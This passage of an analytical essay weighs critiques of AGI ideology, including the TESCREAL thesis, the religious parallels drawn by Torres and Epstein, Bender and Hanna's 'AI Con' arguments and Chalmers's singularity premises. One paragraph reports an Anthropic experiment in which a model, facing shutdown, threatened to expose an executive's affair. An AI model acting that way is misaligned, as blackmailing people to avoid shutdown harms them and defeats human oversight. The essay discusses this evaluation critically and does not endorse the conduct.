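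Torres had already called the bundle a religion in the 2023 essay. They argue that some twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had given people, and invented a replacement. It promises eternal life in a heaven that people build themselves, partly in outer space. AGI takes the place of God, as an all-powerful being that can solve every problem, but becomes a demon if its makers get it wrong. Those who die too early can have a company freeze their bodies until medicine can revive them. Bostrom is a customer of one such company, Alcor, and Altman signed up with Nectome, which preserves brains in the hope of uploading them later. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, from May 2026, Torres adds that the singularity resembles the Rapture, when some Protestants expect Christ to carry believers up to heaven, and that visions of an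 AI apocalypse resemble the last judgement.

Cryonics is the closest of these parallels because, like resurrection, it offers a return to life after death. People pay for it, so their belief is presumably sincere. It is also rare, since by Torres's own count Altman was one of only twenty-five people who had signed up with Nectome. The Rapture is a poor parallel because it separates the saved from everyone else, whereas an intelligence explosion would happen to everybody at once, and an AI that killed all humans would do so without judging them.

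Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, left that faith, and took up transhumanism, which filled what they have called "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about AI and the future of civilisation alongside some of the best-known transhumanists. They now describe themself as an "ardent apostate". Because of this history, few critics know the movement's texts and people as well as Torres does. Their experience also shows that transhumanism can take the place of a church for at least one person, but it is weaker evidence about people who were never religious. Scholars of new religious movements have also long disagreed about how far to trust former members, who often have good reasons to see the worst in what they left.

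A few transhumanists happily call their beliefs a religion. *Blessed by the algorithm*, a study of how people talk about AI online, describes the Turing Church, whose leading members think technology can create gods if none are evident now. Goertzel comes close to this view when he writes that science will deliver "most of the promises of religions". Most rationalists and effective altruists would reject the label, so the argument that their beliefs are religious has to rest on what those beliefs do for them.

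Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, takes the religious reading further than Torres does. In his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024), he describes technology as a whole as the world's most powerful religion and calls for a reformation. Epstein's own job is to give atheists some of what a church gives its members, so he can hardly object to a secular community for resembling a church, but he does object to its certainty. He told Religion News Service that each camp is "deeply confident that their view of AI justifies almost anything". Brennan is happy to accept the label if a religion means a community working for a better world, and says atheists have looked for hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. This doesn't answer the complaint about certainty. But Epstein applies the label to all of technology, so we learn little from it about AGI in particular.

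In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, describes a Silicon Valley faith in salvation through technology and checks its promises against physics and biology. He points out that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be an easier place to live than Mars. He also objects to the belief that growth can go on forever. If humanity's energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun in about a thousand years. Becker's arguments give a reason to think that some of the promises are false, which comparisons with Christianity can't do. But his strongest arguments concern space and immortality, and a machine could outthink people without either.

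David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, made the connection with race several years before the TESCREAL paper. His 2019 essay, *The Great White Robot God*, subtitled "Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy", criticized the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that beings with more of it are superior. Race scientists ranked peoples by this quantity, and AGI enthusiasts expect a machine to stand at the top of the same scale. Some contributors to the 2007 book acknowledged the difficulty, noting that general intelligence had become almost a taboo subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that discussed race and IQ. Golumbia's argument is strongest against people who rank human beings by IQ. Many engineers use "general" only to distinguish a system that can do many things from one that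 can only play chess, which implies no ranking of people.

### Ancestry, membership and goals

AGI believers can share one religion only if the ideologies that Gebru and Torres call the "TESCREAL bundle" form a single movement. Gebru and Torres point to the ideologies' common origins, overlapping membership and shared goals, but their evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Huxley's career alone shows that transhumanism descends from eugenics. Transhumanists usually answer that they have given up the coercion. According to *‘More evolved than you’*, a study of spirituality and psychedelics, since the 1970s they have mostly argued for a right to enhance oneself and one's children, a position known as "liberal eugenics". There were exceptions, and elitism persisted. The psychologist Timothy Leary, for example, proposed sending 5,000 people with superior genes to found a colony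 in space. Still, coercion was what made the first wave of eugenics so terrible, so abandoning it is a major change.

Effective altruism is harder to fit into this lineage. It began with a focus on global poverty, and it owes more to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that rich people should give far more to poor ones. Torres points instead to Singer's later defence of infanticide for some disabled babies, which is a real link to the attitudes of eugenicists, though not to transhumanism. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that the last part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist. She suggested that the movements share a wish to maximise some kind of utility, which is a much looser connection than descent.

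Descent from eugenics also proves little by itself. Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and two other eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, built much of modern statistics, but that doesn't make a medical trial a eugenic project. Gebru and Torres need to show that the old attitudes survive, and they have found some ugly examples. Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s that black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email in 2023, but Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim itself. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring scheme that took points away from members with an IQ below 120. These examples matter because they involve leaders, but they don't show how common the attitudes are. Torres says the attitudes "pop up everywhere" once you start looking,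 but offers no comparison with other groups, such as bankers or professors, of whom much the same might be true.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". The field's early history supports him well. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thinking, more than thirty years before the Extropy Institute was founded. Gebru thinks that AI has had eugenicist undertones since John McCarthy, one of the proposal's writers, but that is a much weaker connection than the direct link she finds in Goertzel.

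Lazar also called the account "highly polemical" and said that Gebru and Torres attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and dangerous, and that the term is new and more scholars are using it. The last point is true. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness, adopts the thesis and applies it to AI safety researchers, attributing "deep ties to eugenics" to them. Still, none of this supplies the missing history, and scholars may cite an idea because they find it useful without having tested it.

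The evidence for overlapping membership is much better, at least among leaders and funders. Yudkowsky was an Extropian and a singularitarian before he founded the rationalist forum. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, and DeepMind's founders secured Thiel's backing after a Singularity Summit in 2010. Altman has said that Yudkowsky interested many people in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* traces how Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, came to prioritize AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky decided that no established field had expertise in the risks, and that nobody had "clearly put more thought into the relevant issues" than Bostrom or the staff of Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.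 *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that AI safety researchers were similarly close-knit, sharing a jargon and relying heavily on trust and reputation.

The overlap is weaker among the wider group of people who work on AI. Brennan notes that many of them have never heard of any of the seven ideologies, and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone building AGI holds these views. Membership is also hard to define. In the 2023 essay, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. A nurse who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets, as effective altruists recommend, meets the second definition but may not meet the first. Any claim about what "TESCREALists" believe therefore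 depends on the definition used. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the AI safety community has also adopted broader perspectives, such as governance and the safety of whole systems, in response to such criticism.

Brennan's main objection is about goals. They find it dishonest to group Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI built as fast as possible, with their own friends. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to let people live as immortals in a vast structure built around the Sun. Torres would answer that such disputes are about timing and risk. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who reject regulation of AI, have visions of the future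 that are "more or less identical".

Brennan concedes much of this. They compare the two sides to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would stand out to a medieval peasant more than their disagreements. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Yudkowsky seems to hold the last assumption even at his most pessimistic. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

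The thinkers at the centre of the movement do share a goal, but how much this matters depends on what one wants to explain. Their common assumptions help a historian understand where talk of superintelligence came from. For a legislator, the difference between banning a technology and leaving it unregulated matters far more than the distant future both sides hope for. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) separates the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, and places the ideas that Gebru and Torres attack in one such conception. A person can want AI systems to be safe without having any view about humanity's future in space.

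Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether the goal includes humanity. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the race would sideline and eliminate our species, and therefore counts Yudkowsky among those who favour extinction. Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Both descriptions can be accurate. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that an uploaded copy is still the same person, and neither side can settle whether that is true by examining the other's motives. If it is true, Yudkowsky wants everyone to live for ever, but if it is false, he is looking forward to a world without people.

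The most ambitious claim about goals is that they caused the AGI race. Torres writes in *TESCREAL*, an entry for an Oxford reference work, that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Altman's remark about Yudkowsky supports this for the founding of OpenAI. The claim is less convincing as an explanation of why the race continues, since the race may no longer depend on the movement. In 2023 Torres acknowledged that Microsoft and Google were also seeking profit, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose founder names AGI as his aim, has no obvious connection to LessWrong or effective altruism.

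### "Apocalypse cult"

One night in April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a twenty-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside, and prosecutors charged him with thirteen felonies, including attempted murder. Religion News Service reported that his parents and lawyer described a history of mental illness. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview and named Yudkowsky as an influence.

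On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote on X that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. He added a photograph of Charles Manson, whose followers committed several murders in 1969. Advocates of AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction" and partly blamed the accelerationists.

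Andreessen had already called concern about AI risk a cult in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay that placed it in a long Western tradition of expecting the end of the world. At that time he used the comparison as a reason to ignore the warnings. By April 2026 he was using it to argue that the people who gave the warnings should answer for a crime, a far more serious charge that needs different evidence. That evidence would include what Yudkowsky told his readers to do. He has said that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international treaty on AI. The proposal is alarming, but it concerns the actions of states and does not authorise a man to use a petrol bomb. Whether his readers resemble a cult hardly matters here, because plenty of secular causes have had violent followers.

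The accelerationists are open to the same accusation. An early website of their movement declared that "we have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe" and ends with a list of "patron saints". It also describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, as a form of murder, and he presumably meant this seriously. The list of saints was presumably a joke, as was the word "TESCREAList", which his Twitter profile included for a while.

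Torres applies the word "religion" to both camps and calls their quarrel a "clash of eschatologies" within one family. Epstein compares it to fighting between denominations. This explains some of the bitterness. Brennan, who rejects most of what Torres says, partly agrees: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." People on the two sides often know each other well. Brennan has friends who work at Anthropic and others who think Anthropic is part of the problem, and regularly goes to parties where half the guests believe the other half are driving humanity extinct.

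## Bender and Hanna's argument about the robot god

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think that people who long for AGI and people who dread it help AI companies in the same way, by telling the public that the companies are building something enormously powerful. Their essay *The Myth of AGI* condenses the case they make in *The AI Con*, a book published in May 2025, in which they call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They write as campaigners, with many jokes and few qualifications, so their reasoning takes some work to extract.

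### From stochastic parrots to the robot god

The argument began as a dispute about meaning. In the late 2010s, some computer scientists started to say that language models understood language. These programs learn from huge amounts of text which words tend to go together. Bender, who had spent years writing grammars for computers, thought it was impossible for them to understand language. She told the podcast Voices of VR that a language pairs forms, such as spellings, with meanings. A model's training text contains only the forms, she said, and a machine can't learn what isn't in its training data.

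In a 2020 paper, Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object. Bender hoped the paper would settle the debate, but she reports that people still come to argue with her.

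"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" followed in 2021. Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together by probability without regard to their meaning. The paper was about the size of language models, not AGI. It warned that training sets had grown too large for anyone to check, that the models' energy use would harm poor communities while bringing them little benefit, and that readers would mistake fluent text for the product of a mind. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, calls it prescient. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper, after the company told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Google maintains that she resigned. Hanna, who worked on the same team, left in 2022 for the institute that Gebru had since founded.

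In 2023, Hanna and Bender used the argument against predictions of extinction, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they replied that the real dangers were already present: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and wrote that people who attribute understanding to such systems do so "purely on faith". The magazine printed the article the next year under a blunter title, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

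### The argument of the essay

The 2025 essay added AGI and the god. With the gaps filled in from the book, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. "AGI" has no precise meaning and refers to no technology that is about to exist.
2. People use the word to inspire awe, as they used "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s.
3. Awe makes a program that predicts words seem fit to deliver social services, do science and solve climate change.
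4. The abundance that AGI will supposedly bring is an excuse for abandoning the current social contract.
5. The hope that AGI will rescue humanity and the fear that it will destroy humanity are two forms of one belief.
6. So when people speak of the promise or threat of AGI, listeners should ask what problems they want to paper over.

Hanna and Bender document that people define AGI in incompatible ways. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set a threshold of $100 billion in profit, which a company might earn from a chatbot of no great intelligence. That last definition is still quite precise, as Hanna and Bender acknowledge, so their examples show that the term has too many meanings rather than none. The other half of the premise, that nothing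 of the kind is imminent, is a forecast, and a list of clashing definitions can't support it.

The claim about awe is partly an interpretation and partly an accusation about motives. The book's best evidence for it is that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. Sellers seem to save the label for products they want buyers to think of as humanlike. Bender and Hanna trace the habit to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, chose "artificial intelligence" partly to keep out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, whom he disliked. Marvin Minsky, another organiser, wrote that year that "human beings are instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Bender and Hanna say such claims appealed to American defence officials anxious to stay ahead of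 the Soviet Union. Now they appeal to investors as well. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning, nearly half of their total investment. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender said in January 2026 that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

Funding did follow the word's use, but that doesn't explain why people used it. Keeping a rival out of a workshop is a petty motive that has little to do with awe. Many philosophers who never applied for a defence grant have agreed with Minsky that people are machines.

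Bender argues that awe leads to misplaced trust because of how people read. We make sense of a sentence by imagining what its writer meant, and we do this so automatically that we imagine a writer even when a program produced the sentence. Designers strengthen the illusion by making chatbots call themselves "I". The label "AI" also encourages misplaced trust by grouping unrelated products, so someone who likes a chatbot's answers or a camera's autofocus may be more willing to let "AI" decide who gets welfare benefits.

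This is a psychological claim that experiments could test, though Bender and Hanna's book relies on cases. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, describes a professor in Texas who suspected his students of using ChatGPT. He pasted in their essays and asked ChatGPT whether it had written them. It answered that it had, and he gave the whole class incomplete grades, which temporarily cost some of the final-year students their diplomas. ChatGPT had no way to determine whether it had written the essays, but its answer read like a person's testimony, and the professor believed it.

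The essay's own examples concern larger hopes and fit the premise less well. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, suggested that AI could solve traffic jams and homelessness. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that autonomous AI scientists would help eliminate all disease in five to ten years. Newsom seems to have been awed by a label. Hassabis may be far too optimistic, but he shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he isn't mistaking a chatbot's output for expertise in biology.

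The premise about the social contract, the loose bargain by which people work and pay taxes in return for wages, services and protection, is mostly about motive. Hanna and Bender quote Marc Andreessen's prediction that AI will "crash wages" and bring a "consumer cornucopia" in which goods cost almost nothing. They also cite Altman's idea of a "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a small share of the AGI's computing time, and find it absurd to suppose that this would meet a person's needs. These examples show that two powerful men expect the bargain to end and have given little thought to what would replace it. It is harder to tell whether they want abundance or an excuse to end the bargain. Hanna and Bender overreach when they write that many believers want to drop every other scientific and socially useful pursuit. They name nobody who does, and effective altruists,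 who worry about AGI as much as anyone, still buy malaria nets.

The closing question is loaded because it presupposes that the speaker has something to hide. It works well on Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people shouldn't worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. Climate change is real, his industry is adding to it, and AGI is his reason for doing nothing about it. The question is less revealing when the speaker profits from neither AI nor the problem.

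### Two sides of one coin

Bender told Voices of VR that AI's "boosters" and "doomers" both believe that AI is a real thing, that it is inevitable and imminent, and that it will be extremely powerful. They disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems, as boosters believe, or kill everyone. She therefore thinks it is wrong to place the two groups at opposite ends of a line with sensible people in the middle, as newspapers tend to do. A sceptic who moves to the middle of that line has already accepted most of what Bender rejects.

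She and Hanna add that the two camps share money and people, and cite each other's blog posts and unreviewed papers instead of properly reviewed research. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes passages of their book in which they write that nearly all doomers consider AI development a net good, and that many have built careers on it. They accept that some of those who sign public warnings are sincere, but think that others, including Altman and Elon Musk, use the danger as "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. Companies do sometimes use fear to sell products. A recent Super Bowl advertisement for Amazon's Alexa+ showed the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining several ways the assistant might kill him, and Amazon presumably expected this to help sales. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*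 (2026) reports that when the BBC asked in May 2026 why AI companies want people to be afraid of them, Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

The book's main example is a forum that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. He opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI destroying humanity, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes guesswork look scientific and lets powerful people picture themselves as heroes. Meanwhile, they write, some Detroit residents had already met a different kind of doom. Police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driving licence to footage of someone else committing a theft. Separate evidence bears on how much talk of AI destroying humanity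 actually draws attention away from harms like this.

The comparison to two sides of a coin fits Altman, who signed the 2023 statement while selling the technology it warned about, but it doesn't describe people who want AGI banned very well. One of the beliefs the two sides are supposed to share is that AGI is inevitable, and people who believed that wouldn't bother to campaign for a ban. It's also hard to see how a company would profit from a law that would end its main line of research.

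Bender and Hanna blur this difference in places by misrepresenting their opponents. In the essay, they describe Yudkowsky as willing to bomb a data centre that a rogue superintelligence has taken over. He actually proposed enforcing a treaty against companies and states, by bombing if necessary, and their version makes this sound like the plot of a film. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, another extract from the book, they say that Musk and Andreessen both believe AGI could end humanity if people develop it badly. Musk has often said so, but Andreessen has compared people who believe it to a cult.

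Bender and Hanna had to deal with a harder case in 2026. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has spent his career on workers' rights and has no AI to sell. In late April he held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and called for a pause and an international treaty. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, an article in the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Muldowney (2025) had already accused him of giving a platform to "boosterism". Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and answered them one at a time in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*.

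Some of their answers are substantive. Hanna thinks that talk of autonomous machines hides the officials and managers who choose to connect those machines to important systems. She also thinks the panel cared too little about the companies' political power, and that safety bills have crowded out laws on discrimination and labour. Bender objects to the comparison with nuclear treaties. She says governments made promises about their own conduct in those treaties, whereas an AI treaty would have them promise to regulate private firms. But governments made that kind of promise in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Private firms made most of those chemicals.

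Bender concedes that Krueger "does sound like he's placing some accountability with the tech companies", and suspects that this is how such people won Sanders over. She calls this insidious, because she thinks anyone who traced the funding would see that neither side represents most people. This charge differs from the one about the coin, because someone can be wrong about the danger and take money from billionaires without secretly trying to sell AI.

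A better defence of the coin metaphor is based on effects rather than motives. Adam Becker has argued that people who predict destruction, even sincerely, serve the same interests as those who promise salvation, because both persuade people that superintelligence is coming and matters more than anything else. Yudkowsky is a good example, since by Altman's account he helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But a warning can also lead to a ban, and Bender and Hanna give no reason to think that Sanders's warning will help the companies more than his proposals would hurt them.

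### Questions and ridicule

The practical advice in *The AI Con* is to stop saying "AI" and ask what a given product automates. Bender and Hanna sort the products into five groups: systems that make decisions about people, that classify things, that recommend things, that transcribe or translate, and that generate text and images. Then they have questions for anyone who faces a particular product:

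- What is it automating? What goes in, and what comes out?
- Does the seller describe it as if it were human?
- Who benefits from it, and who bears the cost when it is wrong?
- Has anyone tested it for this particular use?
- What data did its makers use, and how did they get it?

Bender's example is Hippocratic AI, a company that advertised "nurses" for nine dollars an hour. The system takes in what a patient says and produces text, which a computer reads aloud, so she says it is in no sense a nurse. Giving software an hourly wage already describes it as human, which she treats as a clear sign that someone is overselling it. She says it benefits the people who make money from American medicine and would like to cut costs.

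Nobody needs a doctorate to ask these questions, and Bender says that failing to get an answer can be reason enough to refuse a product. A reviewer for Scroll.in liked that they put the burden of explanation on the industry. The questions are good, but the answers depend on who assesses the product. Bender leaves out the patient who would otherwise get no call after an operation. That patient may be better off with the software, or the software may give a hospital an excuse never to hire a nurse. Someone would have to study what hospitals do to find out.

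After applying these questions, Bender and Hanna still approve of some tools, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need a closer look. They particularly admire Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that builds speech and language tools for its own community and keeps control of the recordings. Bender sees no beneficial use for chatbots, which she calls "synthetic text extruding machines".

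Bender admits that pointing out the harm to others seldom persuades people who enjoy using the technology, and she has yet to meet an enthusiast who gave it up for that reason. One podcast host told Bender and Hanna that he wore a device that recorded his conversations and wrote his diary every evening. He admitted that at least half of what it wrote was wrong and agreed that it invaded other people's privacy, but said he would keep wearing it. Hanna gets further by telling people that their employer may use the technology to take away control of their work, or that they will lose the habit of thinking things through.

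Bender and Hanna also use ridicule. In 2022 Bender came across an hour-long blog post by a Google executive about whether machines can learn how to behave, and couldn't face rebutting every paragraph. Instead, she and Hanna read it aloud on a livestream, with jokes, in the manner of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television series whose characters heckle bad films. They expected to need an hour but hadn't finished after two sessions, and the readings became a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They like to call AI "mathy maths", or SALAMI, short for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences".

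If companies depend on awe, as Bender and Hanna argue, it makes sense to ridicule them, since it is hard to be in awe of something you are laughing at. Their best jokes contain an argument. In a December 2025 episode, Hanna and Bender (2025) discussed a proposed test for AGI in which one item asks the machine to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. Bender remarked that her Python script must be "1% AGI". Any beginner can write such a script, so the item can hardly measure intelligence. Not every joke has a point like this. In the episode about Sanders, Bender complained that Tegmark blew into his microphone, which has no bearing on whether he is right.

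The comic names also do some of what Bender and Hanna accuse the industry of doing. "Synthetic text extruding machine" encourages people to think badly of a product before they have examined it, much as "artificial intelligence" encourages them to think well of it. Bender might reply that her phrase is at least accurate. She takes word choice very seriously, and in 2026 she and Nanna Inie published an essay about it, followed by a guide to discussing these systems without making them sound human. She also denies that she is refusing to look at the facts. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) rejects the suggestion that opponents of AI are frightened, ignorant or engaged in wishful thinking, and describes them as actively fighting AI.

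### Whether a vague word can guide real work

People often work towards things they can't define. Doctors cure people without an agreed definition of health. The history in *The AI Con* seems to offer another example. Bender and Hanna say that "artificial intelligence" had no coherent meaning in 1956, when it covered everything from networks of artificial neurons to programming languages, yet the research that followed led to the spell-checkers and scan readers they approve of.

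Bender and Hanna answer this from the same history. For years before the 2010s, "AI" was an unfashionable label, and companies that worked on speech recognition, translation and image processing didn't use it. Their engineers had narrow goals and could tell when they had met them, which Bender and Hanna think is not true of AGI. They share Gebru's objection to building a machine for everything, and follow her and Mitchell in calling AGI an "unscoped technology" and therefore an invalid goal for engineers. Hanna compares tests of general ability to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After rooms of assorted objects, he reaches a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Bender adds that a technology can be useful everywhere without being vague. An electrician can put a wire to many uses because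 it carries current in a known way.

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors offered the sort of definition that critics had asked for: AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as memory and reasoning. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Hanna and Bender responded in the episode with the Python joke. Their strongest point was that psychologists designed such tests for people, and nobody has shown that they measure the same thing in a machine. A person who does well in an advanced history exam has probably learned to think about history, but a program may instead have absorbed the study guides. Bender also asked why speed should count, since a mind made of rocks and tides might take geological ages to answer and still be intelligent.

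Bender and Hanna also criticise the definition's origins. It rests on a theory of intelligence that bears the names of Raymond Cattell, who wrote in favour of eugenics, and John Carroll, who signed a 1994 public letter on intelligence research that they regard as a defence of *The Bell Curve*. They argue that any attempt to rank minds on a single scale is a eugenic project, whoever undertakes it. But a bad origin doesn't make a measurement wrong, just as Francis Galton's support for eugenics doesn't invalidate correlation, which he helped develop.

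Hanna and Bender's complaint changes when they turn to Hendrycks's definition, which isn't vague. They object that it measures the wrong thing. That may well be true, but people can correct a bad measure, which they can't do with a word that has no meaning. When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took twenty years, Bender answered, "I think it's never gonna happen". Her forecast also fits awkwardly with the charge of vagueness, because she needs a fairly good idea of what superintelligence would be to be sure that it will never happen.

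### If AI turned out to be strong

A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that Bender and Hanna's book describes the AI of 2020 and that they admit they don't use the systems they write about. They could answer that researchers can study a drug's side effects without taking it. A more serious question is how much of their argument depends on AI being weak.

Bender still thinks it weak because of the octopus argument, but that argument is about understanding, and most definitions of AGI are about performance. If a machine designs a sound bridge, people can use it whether or not the machine understands what a river is. The octopus failed the islander because it could give no useful advice about the bear. Good advice would have made it useful, even if Bender could still say that it understood nothing.

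In the 2026 episode, Bender described AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, as text extruders connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna dismissed Krueger's statement that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code as "bullshit". But AI does now write most of the code at those companies, and random actions don't produce working programs. They also discussed an Anthropic experiment in which a model, when given information that an executive meant to shut it down, threatened to reveal his affair. Bender called this "interactive fiction". She is right that the company and the affair were invented, but a model with access to a real email account could send the same threat to a real person, even if it was only continuing a story.

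Much of Bender and Hanna's argument would still hold if AI were highly capable, and some of it would be stronger. Robert Williams went to jail because software made a mistake, and better software might have spared him. But the apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates do harm because they work. Bender and Hanna say the same of the system that the Israeli army used in 2023 to find many more targets in Gaza. Hanna likes a remark she saw online that the problem language models are meant to solve is wages. A model that can do people's jobs threatens their wages more than one that can't, and makes the fate of the social contract a more urgent question.

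If AI proved capable, the word "con" would no longer fit, since a con artist sells something that doesn't work. It would also be harder to dismiss extinction as a fantasy, because that dismissal rests largely on the belief that AI can't do much. Bender and Hanna could have argued that a few companies shouldn't control AI, whatever it can do. Hanna came close to this in 2025, when she called language models "a question of power". They may avoid making this their main argument because it would mean conceding the companies' boasts about their technology.

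Bender's hopes for stopping or slowing AI don't depend on whether chatbots understand people. After she spoke at the Stevens Institute of Technology in April 2026, Horgan asked her what chance there was of doing so when AI's makers were so rich and had the president on their side. She pointed to the towns, and the politicians of both parties, who are opposing new data centres. People can oppose a data centre because they don't want higher electricity bills, whatever they think of chatbots.

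## The reply that a religious resemblance refutes nothing

Kurzweil's singularity has long had an unflattering nickname, "the Rapture of the Nerds". The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* repeats it and suggests that his book needed a new title. One offended enthusiast replied, in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, that the singularity is atheist, because science will replace God's hypothetical powers with real ones. That reply more or less concedes the comparison. More careful defenders don't much mind the resemblance, because they think it has little bearing on what machines will do. They ask critics to say which step of the reasoning is wrong.

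### Premises that critics can attack without mentioning religion

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, set out the steps in a form that makes them easy to attack. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument, slightly reworded, is:

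1. Barring defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Barring defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Barring defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because if he did, he would only be saying that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

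He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He bases the second premise on the steady improvement of computer technology, and the third on Good's idea that better designers design still better designers.

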